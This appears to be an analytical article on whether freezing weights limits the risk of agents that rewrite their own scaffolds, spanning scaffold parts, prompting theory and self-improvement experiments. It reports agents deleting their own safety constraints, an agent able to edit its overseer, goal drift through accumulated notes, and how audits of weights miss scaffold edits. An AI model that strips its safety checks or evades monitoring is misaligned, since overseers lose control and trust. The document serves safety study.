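# Does freezing model weights bound the risks of agents that rewrite their own scaffolding?

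## What freezing the weights leaves free to change

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web and keep notes from one day to the next. The model's weights are the numbers, which developers set by training, that determine how it turns input text into output text. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, includes the prompts, memory, tools, control code and permissions. For years people wrote scaffolds by hand, but a growing number of systems now let an agent revise its own scaffold from run to run. The weights stay frozen, meaning that nobody updates them while the agent works or improves itself.

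A model gets its abilities and dispositions from training, so freezing an agent's weights should limit how capable it becomes and how far its goals move, and should make it easier for people to oversee. Whether it does depends on how much of the agent's behaviour comes from the weights.

### One task, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a broken date filter. The model on its own cannot see the code, run a command or remember its last attempt. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how the scaffold supplies these abilities. The scaffold first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call: standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and notes from earlier sessions. The model answers with text, perhaps a request to open a file. The scaffold turns that text into a command,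 runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment), trims the result and adds it to the context for the next call. This can go on for hundreds of turns. When the model signals that it has finished, the scaffold intercepts the signal and runs the tests. It sends any failures back to the model for repair. Once the tests pass, it ends the run and stores information according to its memory rules.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, write a system with frozen weights W and a changeable scaffold C as the pair S = (W, C). They compare it to a craftsman who can do more with better tools even though his hands become no more dexterous. The weights define a function from contexts to probabilities over outputs. Freezing the weights fixes this function, but changes to C can still alter which contexts the model receives and what happens to its outputs.

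How much C matters is partly an empirical question. Shah and Kathrotia report, drawing on earlier comparisons, that when the same model runs in different production scaffolds, its typical failures (quitting before testing, repeating a failed command, overflowing its context) vary more with the scaffold's design than with the model family. The number of tokens, or chunks of text, an agent uses per solved task can differ tenfold.

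They also give a rule for distinguishing scaffold failures from model failures. If the model's reasoning identifies the right fix but the editing tool rejects the patch's format, the scaffold is at fault. If every tool works and all retries still fail on the logic of the problem, the model is at fault and editing the scaffold is pointless. This second diagnosis is less reliable, because a model that fails on a whole problem may solve it when a different scaffold splits it into parts.

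### The parts an agent can edit

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into seven functions, including the main loop, the sandbox and the logs. The list below groups the editable parts slightly differently.

Instructions are the easiest to change. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, rebuilds the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) at every reasoning step, according to its *Harness Architecture* documentation. An edit to the instruction file or the memory file therefore takes effect at the next step, without a restart. An agent with write access to those files can change its own instructions during a task.

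Memory works more slowly. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes an agent that fails because it used the wrong date format in a call to another program. A second agent examines the record of the run, finds the cause and writes a short lesson to long-term storage. When a similar task comes up, a similarity search finds the lesson and places it at the front of the context. The framework writes the resulting behaviour as π_θ(a | s, m, L), the probability of action a given the situation s, the memory m and the lesson L. L is the only new term, and the weights θ are unchanged.

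An agent with frozen weights can still write new programs to use as tools. Wei and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the coding agent Codex, working through simulated office spreadsheets, wrote its own tools for looking up and summarising data in batches and kept them for later tasks. On the first task its tool calls fell from 13 to 3, though it used 15.7% more tokens because it also had to make the tools. By the fifth task it had saved about 110,000 tokens overall. This was one demonstration, and its two sets of figures disagree slightly about the first task, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the amounts.

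The control loop determines when the agent continues and when it stops. Typical edits add a check that prevents a run from ending before the tests have passed, or a breaker that interrupts a command after repeated failures. Automated optimisers have found these edits on their own in several of the systems Shah and Kathrotia review.

Context compaction arguably deserves more attention than it gets. Long runs outgrow the text a model can take in, so the scaffold summarises or deletes older turns. Shah and Kathrotia list dropping an earlier constraint from a summary as a common scaffold fault. A user's instruction not to touch the billing code can be lost this way without anyone deciding to remove it.

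Delegation is how an agent splits work among copies of itself or other models. For coding sessions lasting several hours, Anthropic settled on three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator. In an earlier design, one agent wrote a task list and another worked through it, using files to carry context between sessions. An agent that can edit this arrangement could add a role or change the evaluator's instructions.

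Permissions include the sandbox, the approval prompts and the logs. An edit as short as one line might add a command to the list of those that run without human approval, which is a different kind of change from adding a note about date formats.

Across all of these parts, Wei and colleagues distinguish state that the model interprets from code that executes. They classify an edit by what the edited item does, regardless of the language it is written in. A script that only reorders existing operations counts as interpreted state, while a change to how one of those operations works counts as a change to code. In a memory store, for example, tidying the entries changes interpreted state, while rewriting the function that decides which entries to retrieve changes code.

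The difference between text and code matters for safety because text acts only through the model. Each new instruction is still processed by W, so behaviors learned in training, including a tendency to refuse harmful requests, can still take effect. A code edit can bypass the model. If it removes an approval step, that step is gone whatever the model would have answered. Code can also give the agent new abilities. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an agent that writes a script to run tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds to check patches it previously had no way of checking. Text edits pose a different problem for reviewers, because comparing two versions shows which sentence changed but not how the model will respond to it.

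### The self-rewriting loop

A single edit to any of these parts need not worry anyone much. The interesting case is a process that keeps making them. Wei and colleagues define it by a short recurrence, in which H stands for the scaffold:

H_k = Update(H_{k−1}, B_k)

At round k, the current scaffold H_{k−1} runs a batch of tasks with the model M. The batch B_k holds the records of those runs, their outcomes and any feedback. The update step diagnoses problems, proposes and assesses revisions, and decides whether to adopt one. If no proposal passes the admission test, the scaffold is unchanged and H_k = H_{k−1}. M has no index because it is the same model in every round.

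A self-rewriting agent meets two conditions that distinguish it from software under ordinary maintenance. First, it uses feedback from its own runs to build or select revisions algorithmically, and it keeps the ability to do so again. Second, the accepted revisions persist, so that a later run loads them. Learning a reusable procedure qualifies, but adding lines to a log or summarising old context under fixed rules does not. Under this definition, an agent is still self-rewriting if a person approves every revision.

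In *Self-Harness* (Hu, 2026), for example, one fixed model searches records of its own runs for recurring weaknesses, proposes small scaffold edits to address them, and adopts an edit only after regression tests, which check that it has not broken something that used to work. Some other systems use a separate coding model to propose edits, so the agent's frozen weights are not the only weights shaping the scaffold. Some, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also let the loop rewrite the code that generates the edits.

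In the definition, Wei and colleagues place the final evaluator, the tests or judge whose score determines which changes are kept, outside the part that the agent may edit. Shah and Kathrotia likewise recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. In a real deployment, this separation depends on somebody setting the file permissions correctly.

The idea is older than language models. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, traces it to I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 1965, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that surpasses people in all intellectual activities and can design better machines. In 2008, Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that applies its intelligence to the machinery producing that intelligence. By then, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO (1983) had already revised its own heuristics,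 the rules of thumb that guided its search. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a theoretical design, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Today's agents rely on test scores instead of proofs. STOP, a 2023 system from Eric Zelikman and colleagues, used a fixed language model to improve the program that called it. In online discussions of AI safety, one commenter imagined a frozen model with a place to keep notes that would record hypotheses, test them, write itself better prompts, and eventually outpace an equally frozen model that was supposed to audit it. The commenter did not think this especially probable, but apart from the ending, it describes the loop above fairly well.

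### The case for freezing

The best-known advantage of freezing weights concerns the model's values. If training has given a model a disposition to be honest or to decline dangerous requests, that disposition is stored in the weights, and the agent's notes cannot overwrite it there. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook on building agents, Roitman (2026) treats persistent self-modification, and weight updates above all, as the route by which an agent could alter its own values. He advises keeping weight updates out of production systems. He considers it safer to let an agent write skills (reusable packages of instructions and code), provided that people review new skills and that tests cover safety as well as capability. His model case is Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft and stored what it learned as small programs, which anyone could read and delete.

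The other large advantage of scaffold edits is that they are legible. Wei and colleagues point out that people can read instructions, memory records and code directly and compare versions, whereas explaining why two sets of weights behave differently may take controlled experiments. Roitman recommends keeping the skill library under version control, so that every change has a date and an author and operators can return to any earlier state. A scaffold edit also doesn't create a new checkpoint, a saved set of weights that somebody would have to store, test and track. Scaffold edits work through a commercial interface, without access to the weights, which is convenient but means that the model's developer may never see the resulting scaffold.

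Roitman regards weight updates as the main danger, but he also sees risks in changes that leave the weights frozen. His risk table gives its top rating, very high, to both fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and an agent's changes to its own graph or topology (the arrangement of steps and connections it works through). It rates an agent's editing of its own system prompt as high risk and skill writing as medium. Roitman warns that an agent editing its system prompt may drift from its original objective. He also reports early experiments in which agents able to rewrite their own code deleted their safety constraints to run faster.

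*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent's state by four components: the model's parameters, the agent's memory and context, its tools and skills, and its workflow, including how it routes work among agents. Freezing the weights fixes only the parameters, so the other three can still change. In the survey's terms, safety has to be preserved through every transition from one state to the next, and a selection step that leaves out a relevant constraint can keep an update whose safety assumptions no longer hold.

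Rollback has limits too. Restoring last week's files cannot undo an email already sent, and Wei and colleagues give more serious examples, such as a robot that has injured someone or a patient who was not treated in time. Within the software, recovery must also cover the skills, memories and caches that the agent derived from the bad revision. An operator will also roll back a change only if somebody has noticed it.

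### Three meanings of "bound"

The claim that frozen weights bound the risk can mean at least three things, and people often present evidence for one as if it proved the others.

Let V*(W) be the best performance that any scaffold could draw from a model with weights W. If this maximum exists, exceeding it requires different weights, however the agent rewrites its scaffold C. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that it exists. Even if it does, it could be far above the agent's present performance, in which case it offers little reassurance.

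Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues hypothesise that whether an agent with frozen weights improves steadily depends on its reachable set, the solutions it can produce with its present model and scaffold. While that set stays fixed, repeated revision must bring diminishing returns. If rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set, performance may jump after a flat stretch, and earlier test results may not apply to the new scaffold. The researchers specify an experiment to test this hypothesis but have not run it.

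An inspector who compares an agent's weights before and after a month of self-rewriting will find them identical. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observe that this kind of check detects an agent that trains its model during use, but not one that rewrites its scaffold. They add that developers' safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training.

All three questions apply to an agent's goals as well as its capability: how far the goals could change under fixed weights, whether they would change gradually, and who would see it. The answers for goals may differ from those for capability. An agent can be far too weak to alarm anyone and still, as notes and small edits accumulate, come to pursue something its users never asked for.

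## What a fixed model can be made to do through its context

A self-rewriting agent cannot change the function that its frozen weights define, but it controls much of the function's input. Its range of behaviour therefore depends on how much the function's outputs can vary with the input. Most of the apparent conflict between theoretical results on this question comes from differences in their assumptions. Some theorists have proved that a frozen model can carry out any computation, while others have found that no prefix added to a small frozen model's input will make it sort a list in descending order.

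### Running any program on a frozen model

Computer scientists usually measure computing power against the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other one, so it can run any program. A language model alone is less powerful. Because it takes in a bounded amount of text, *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) places it in the same class as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and no tape to write on.

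*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connects a frozen Google language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external store of named entries, one of which always holds the next prompt. In each cycle, a small program fetches that prompt, fills in any stored values it refers to and sends it to the model. The model's reply contains assignments, such as a new symbol for one entry or a new prompt to run next. The program copies these into the store and repeats the cycle until the next prompt is "halt". The model acts as the processor and the store as its memory. Schuurmans restricted the connecting program to simple pattern matching so that it could not be the source of the computing power.

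Schuurmans then wrote prompts that make the model imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. When that machine is in state A and reads a 0, for example, it must write a 0, move one step to the right and enter state B. To prove the imitation exact, he only had to check that the model replied correctly for every combination of state and symbol. There are 29 distinct cases, because one state ignores the symbol. With random sampling switched off, the model got all 29 right.

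So a frozen model with a memory can run any program, provided that the memory is unlimited and the model never makes a mistake. Schuurmans found the behaviour brittle. Some models failed altogether, and he could not get reliable answers to "if, then, else" instructions, so he simplified them to "if, then".

In a follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the connecting program. They appended the model's output to the end of its own input as the reading window moved along, and found a single system prompt under which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of another universal system. The method is slow. For a stored string of n symbols, imitating one leftward move of the tape head takes 2n steps, and one rightward move takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, a leftward move takes 200 steps and a rightward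 move takes 980,400.

A corollary in the same paper shows that a 4-gram model, which predicts each symbol from the three before it and understands nothing, can also imitate any Turing machine under this procedure. This makes the universality result less impressive. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, most general-purpose programming languages are also universal, and the definition puts no limit on time or memory.

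Later work has mostly clarified the conditions under which the theorem holds. *Neural Paging* (2026) explicitly requires that the external memory grow with the input and that the retrieval of stored items meet a stated standard. Most current language models are transformers. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) shows that a fixed transformer with finite numerical precision is not Turing complete, but that for every Turing machine, some agent built from such transformers with a memory, tools and a loop computes the same thing. The agent may differ from machine to machine. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) has a stronger result, a single transformer for which every computable function has its own prompt. However, that transformer was purpose-built, and an ordinarily trained model may not have this property.

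These results are almost too strong to be useful for assessing a self-rewriting agent. Most coding agents can already run Python, which is universal even without the model. A long enough scaffold could contain the code of a better AI system and use the frozen model only to start it. The ceiling on what any scaffold could achieve, V*(W), therefore means little unless we also limit the scaffold's size, its running time and who has to write it. In a self-rewriting agent, the frozen model has to write the scaffold itself, and the universality theorems don't show whether it can.

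### Context as a temporary change of weights

A model can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. People sometimes compare this to training the model a little on those examples. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the comparison holds in an exact sense.

Each block of a transformer has two parts. Attention mixes information from other positions into the token being processed. A small feed-forward network then works on the result, beginning by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let x be the token, A(x) the output of attention without any context, and A(C,x) the output with context C. With the context present, the first multiplication gives W A(C,x). Dherin and colleagues look for a change of weights ΔW that would give the same result with the context removed:

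(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C,x)

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves

ΔW A(x) = W (A(C,x) − A(x))

and one matrix that satisfies this is

ΔW = W (A(C,x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying the right-hand side by A(x) confirms the formula, because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖² and cancels the denominator. The formula requires only that A(x) be non-zero. Other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It has rank one, so it changes what the layer does to inputs along A(x) but not to inputs perpendicular to it.

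In a simple example, there are two dimensions and W is the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. If A(x) = (1, 0) and the context shifts it to A(C,x) = (1, 1), the difference is (0, 1) and the squared length of A(x) is 1, so ΔW is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Applied to (1, 0), this patched matrix returns (1, 1), the same vector W returns when the context is present.

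If a different token x′ has A(x′) = (0, 1) and the same context shifts it to (1, 1), the formula gives a ΔW with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The earlier patch would not work for this token, because it leaves (0, 1) unchanged. A single context is therefore equivalent to a different weight change for each token the model processes. Without the context, A(C,x) becomes A(x), so the difference and ΔW are both zero.

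Real transformers stack many such blocks and add shortcuts around them. The full theorem covers these by adding a change to the bias, a vector each layer adds to its result. Dherin and colleagues tested it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The ordinary run with context and the patched run without it agreed to about 10⁻⁶.

They also rewrite the token-by-token changes as steps of gradient descent, the procedure by which developers train models. They acknowledge that any sequence of added changes can be written this way, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Their comparison with real training is better evidence. They fine-tuned the same small model on the examples that they otherwise put in its context. Test error fell in much the same way in both cases, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. The task was again regression, which is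 very different from an agent repairing software.

The equivalence is purely mathematical, and no computer calculates ΔW during normal use. The change vanishes with the context, but a scaffold that loads the same memory file into every call brings it back each time. In a further experiment, on a one-layer transformer, Dherin and colleagues averaged the changes over up to 100 sample queries to get a single static patch. The more queries they used, the better the patch reproduced the context's effect on queries left out of the average. If something similar holds in large models, a note that an agent keeps in its memory works roughly like a small, lasting edit to the weights that no checkpoint records.

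Every context corresponds to some change of weights for each token, but a change of weights does not necessarily correspond to any context, because the shift from A(x) to A(C,x) has to be one that attention can produce with its own frozen weights.

### What prompts draw out and what they fail to create

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) examined what attention with frozen weights can and cannot produce. They studied prefix-tuning, which places a few extra vectors before the input at every attention layer and trains only those vectors. Because the vectors need not correspond to words, a prefix can do everything a written prompt in the same place can do, and more. Any limit on what prefixes can do therefore applies to such prompts too.

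Attention gives each token a set of shares, adding up to one, that determine how much it takes from each other token. Each share is the exponential of a matching score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. A prefix adds a term to that sum and leaves the numerators alone. If a token divided its attention 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among three others, and a prefix now takes half, the shares become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their proportions stay the same. Writing p for the share that the prefix takes, t for the original output and v for the prefix's own fixed contribution, the new output is

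t′ = p v + (1 − p) t

The prefix can pull the output towards v, more strongly for some inputs than for others, but it cannot make the layer attend most to a token that it used to ignore. Petrov and colleagues confirmed this pattern in the first layer of Meta's language model LLaMA.

In one experiment, a tiny transformer learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Further training of its weights taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy. Training only a prefix for the same task, with the weights frozen, resulted in 0% accuracy. The model had learned to look for the smallest digits first, and descending order requires looking for the largest first.

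Prefixes worked far better when the model already had the needed ability. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model on a mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. With nothing to indicate the task, the model chose among the four roughly at random. With a suitable prefix, it performed the chosen task between 90% and 98% of the time. Their explanation is that the model computes all four answers in parallel and the prefix biases the output towards one of them. In a deeper model, a prefix even produced a combination absent from training, sorting up and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But accuracy was only 1% when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs. A low-rank weight update learned this counting task to 92%, while a prefix of twelve vectors with exactly as many adjustable parameters scored 0%, so the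 number of parameters was evidently not the obstacle.

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Petrov and colleagues conclude that if prompts can only bring out what a model has already learned, successful jailbreaks suggest that safety training hid the harmful abilities without removing them.

The limit holds within one attention layer, but how far it extends to large models is less certain. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that a prefix in a lower layer changes what the higher layers receive, and so can change where they attend. Petrov and colleagues knew this and argued that the indirect effect is still weaker than changing the weights, but most of their experiments used toy models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of full-sized language models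 but performed badly anyway. The single-layer algebra still holds, but this result suggests that something else limits prefixes in practice. The argument also covers only text placed before the input. Whether text placed after it can do more is an open question, which matters for agents because tool results arrive after the user's request.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities learned from its training data and updates them on the evidence in its context. A prompt is chosen evidence, so it can shift probability from one possibility to another but cannot raise a probability that started at zero. Some target tasks therefore cannot be reached with any prompt and require changing the weights.

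Other theorems, however, show how much a prefix can do. The same Oxford group followed its negative result with Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*. According to a review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), the paper shows that a frozen transformer with the right prefix can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences as closely as one likes. One attention head is enough, but the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, go further by constructing prefixes of free-form vectors that make a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate any reasonably smooth function.

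A network with random weights has no skills to draw out, so everything specific to the function must be in the prompt. In Hsu and Lai's construction, the network imitates a classical statistical method that estimates a value by averaging over nearby known points. This requires a long prompt, large numbers in the prompt and a wide network. Petrov and colleagues had already built a miniature example in 2023, a transformer that reads its answers from a lookup table packed into one vector. They remarked that anyone who already had such a table would not need a learning algorithm. The universality theorems are compatible with the sorting experiments, because the theorems concern what a prompt can carry when written by someone who knows the function, while the experiments concern what a trained model can do with its existing skills when given a short prompt.

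Most self-rewriting agents write words rather than free-form vectors, and words carry less information. Petrov and colleagues give a counting argument. If the vocabulary has ten tokens, and the prompt, query and answer are one token each, there are ten possible prompts but ten billion ways to assign answers to queries, so almost all assignments are out of reach whatever the model's weights.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) extends the analysis to ordinary text prompts of any practical length. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. When a prompt is much shorter than the answer, its influence fades as the answer goes on, and the model will usually still fail at a long task it could not solve without the prompt. When a prompt is much longer than the answer, the query has too little influence, and the model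 gives the same answer to every query of the same length that ends in the same token. Prompts whose length keeps pace with the answer's can avoid both problems, at least for some transformers.

These theorems don't quantify "much longer". Coding agents routinely give short answers from very long contexts, so the length at which the context drowns out the query is presumably far beyond ordinary use. The theorems also assume the same prompt for every query in a task, so some of their limits don't apply to an agent with a memory, which can look up different notes for different queries and spread a long answer over many calls.

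Yu and colleagues also calculate how many test cases are needed to guarantee that a prompt's success rate on them will be close to its success rate on the wider run of cases. The number grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, their formula gives nearly 890,000 cases for a gap of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers the worst prompt of that length, and a typical one may need far fewer. Still, an agent that revises its instructions against a few dozen tasks has no such guarantee.

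### Which outputs a short prompt can force

Whether a prompt can make a model produce a particular output is a separate question from whether it can teach the model something. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) approaches the first question with tools from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system into a desired state. Some text x₀ is fixed, and an engineer may put a prompt u of at most k tokens in front of it. The reachable set is every output y that some such prompt makes the model produce. This set is narrower than the reachable set of a whole agent, which also includes whatever tools and memory can contribute.

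Their main theorem concerns one attention layer. Take the layer's output for x₀ alone and measure the part of it that is perpendicular to the desired output. A prompt has to cancel this part, and each prompt token can contribute only a limited amount towards that, which Bhargava and colleagues call γ. The target is out of reach for every prompt of k tokens if

perpendicular part > k γ

If the perpendicular part has length 5 and γ is 0.5, no prompt shorter than ten tokens can produce the target. The value of γ depends on x₀, the layer's weight matrices and how large the prompt's vectors may be. The bound grows in proportion to the prompt length k, so the theorem rules out fewer targets for longer prompts. A target it does not rule out may still be unreachable, and the bound does not carry over directly to a model with dozens of layers.

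Bhargava and colleagues tested whole models experimentally. Using 5,000 Wikipedia snippets of 8 to 32 tokens, they searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b or Llama-7b continue a snippet with a chosen token. When the target was the token that came next in the original text, they succeeded at least 97% of the time. For 25 snippets, they tried each of the 75 most probable next tokens under the model and found prompts that produced at least 85% of them. When they drew targets at random from the whole vocabulary, including tokens with almost no probability, they still succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b.

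In that last experiment, among the targets that could be reached, the unlikely ones needed prompts about as long as the likely ones did. In some cases four tokens or fewer turned the least likely continuation into the most likely. The probability that a model gives to an output under normal conditions is thus a poor guide to whether some prompt can force it. A developer who sees a model almost never produce a phrase in testing has learned little about whether it will produce that phrase in an unusual context.

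The percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. They may still overstate what an agent could do. For prompts of four tokens or more, the search used a gradient-based method from jailbreak research, which requires access to the weights, and an agent that reaches its model through a commercial interface has no such access. The prompts also did not have to make sense. Bhargava and colleagues looked only at the first token of the output, on models that are small and old by today's standards, and left longer outputs, reasoning and tool use to later work. Forcing one token is much easier than getting a model to pursue a plan over hundreds of steps, although it may be enough to turn the first word of a refusal into the first word of an answer.

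### New behaviour without new skills

An agent's behaviour can change widely while its weights stay frozen. Its ability to learn new skills is more restricted, but theory does not settle by how much. The negative results apply to single layers, toy models or a prompt working alone, and an agent has other resources, such as running code. One line of Python would have done the task that no prefix could teach the small transformer, sorting backwards, but that model could not have written the line. A large model can write it, test it, store it and use it again. The main limit on such an agent is which programs and notes it can discover with its existing abilities, and only experiments with real agents can measure that.

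Changing a model's goals seldom requires teaching it a new skill. A model that can write both candid and misleading reports needs only a context that favours misleading ones. The four-task experiment was similar: a prefix had to make the model do one of several things it could already do, and this worked at least nine times in ten. The limits on prompting may hold back an agent that tries to become more capable by rewriting its instructions, but they offer much less protection against an agent whose accumulated notes direct its existing abilities to a different purpose.

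## How agents rewrite their scaffolding and how much they gain

Since 2025, several groups have measured how good a scaffold a frozen model can write for itself. Most start with a bare scaffold, let the agent edit it over several rounds, and compare benchmark scores before and after. The results range from gains of about 40 percentage points to losses. Differences in how bare the first scaffold was and how much computation the agent used explain much of this range.

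### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known of these systems. The system starts with one coding agent, which runs on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. A run lasts 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent, and the new agents accumulate in an archive.

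An iteration starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. The system favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent with benchmark score α and n working children receives the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, only about twice that of a childless agent that solves 20% of its tasks. Weak agents therefore keep a real chance of becoming parents.

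A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It reads the log of the failed task, the parent's code and attempted repair, and the benchmark's private tests. It then proposes one improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue, the kind of request that programmers file against a shared codebase. Since o1 sees the private tests, it could in principle pass the answers on to the agent. It is instructed to propose improvements that are not specific to any one issue or repository, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of memorised tests when they inspected the logs and edits by hand.

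The parent then works on the issue as it would any other programming task, except that it edits its own code. This produces a new agent, which the system tests in stages to save money. The new agent first attempts ten tasks, mainly to show that it still works, and then 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive attempts another 140.

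A new agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it performs no better than its parent. About half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest. The agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, which human reviewers have checked for solvability. On the subset that Zhang and colleagues used, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over the 80 iterations. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages, on which the agents were tested with o3-mini. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winning agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate the winner's ability in this way.

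The improvements were fairly ordinary software engineering. The agent wrote tools for viewing selected lines of a file and for replacing a particular string, so it no longer had to rewrite the whole file. It also added a routine that attempts a task several times and has a model choose the best attempt. This routine improves accuracy by using more computation, and the higher-scoring agents did cost more to run than the original. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents.

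Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements carried over to a benchmark not used in the search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The benefit was much smaller in the other direction, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench against a baseline of 20.0%. This is probably because SWE-bench tasks often require edits across several files, so an agent evolved on them has had to solve problems that seldom arise in the single-file Polyglot exercises. The improvements also carried over to other models, though very unevenly.

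Two ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, show where the gains came from. In the first, the original agent did all the editing, so the editor never improved, but this version still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on the Polyglot subset. In the second, there was no archive and each new agent descended from the latest working one, so a single bad edit could hamper every later agent. This version reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench and stayed at 14.0% on Polyglot. Another variant kept the archive but always chose the top scorer as parent, and it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot.

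On SWE-bench, an editor that never improved produced 19 of the 30 points gained. The recursive part, in which a better agent makes better edits, accounts for at most the other 11. Its share may be smaller, because the full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the two ablations cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

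Newer models have since far surpassed these scores. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose only tool is a shell, which is fewer tools than the Darwin Gödel Machine started with. The model solved 93.1% of 391 easier tasks and 37 of the 45 hardest. Some of the rise may be due to training data, which probably includes SWE-bench because it is public, but two weeks of self-rewriting in 2025 raised scores less than the next generations of models did.

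### What agents may edit and which edits survive

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let their agent, SICA, edit everything in its Python codebase. This included its overseer, a model that by default checks every 30 seconds whether the agent has strayed from its task or got stuck, and can cancel its work. In each iteration the best version so far looks through the archive of earlier versions, settles on an improvement and implements it. The best version is the one with the highest utility:

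U = 0.5 p + 0.25 (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

Here p is the benchmark score, between 0 and 1. Solving a problem for $2 in two minutes earns 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. An instant, free failure earns 0.5, about as much as a success that uses nearly all the money and time allowed.

Over 15 iterations and about $7,000, SICA's success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with the rate reaching 38% at iteration 4, falling to 27% at iteration 8, rising to 47% at iteration 9, and dropping back to 27% at iteration 13 before peaking at iteration 14. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so the peak may overstate the agent's success rate, but chance cannot explain the whole rise. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, SICA improved from 65% to 71%.

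SICA gained very little on AIME, a mathematics contest, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The reasoning model inside it, o3-mini, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA by itself, yet the agent as a whole averaged 76%. The main agent often passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning aids SICA had added interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

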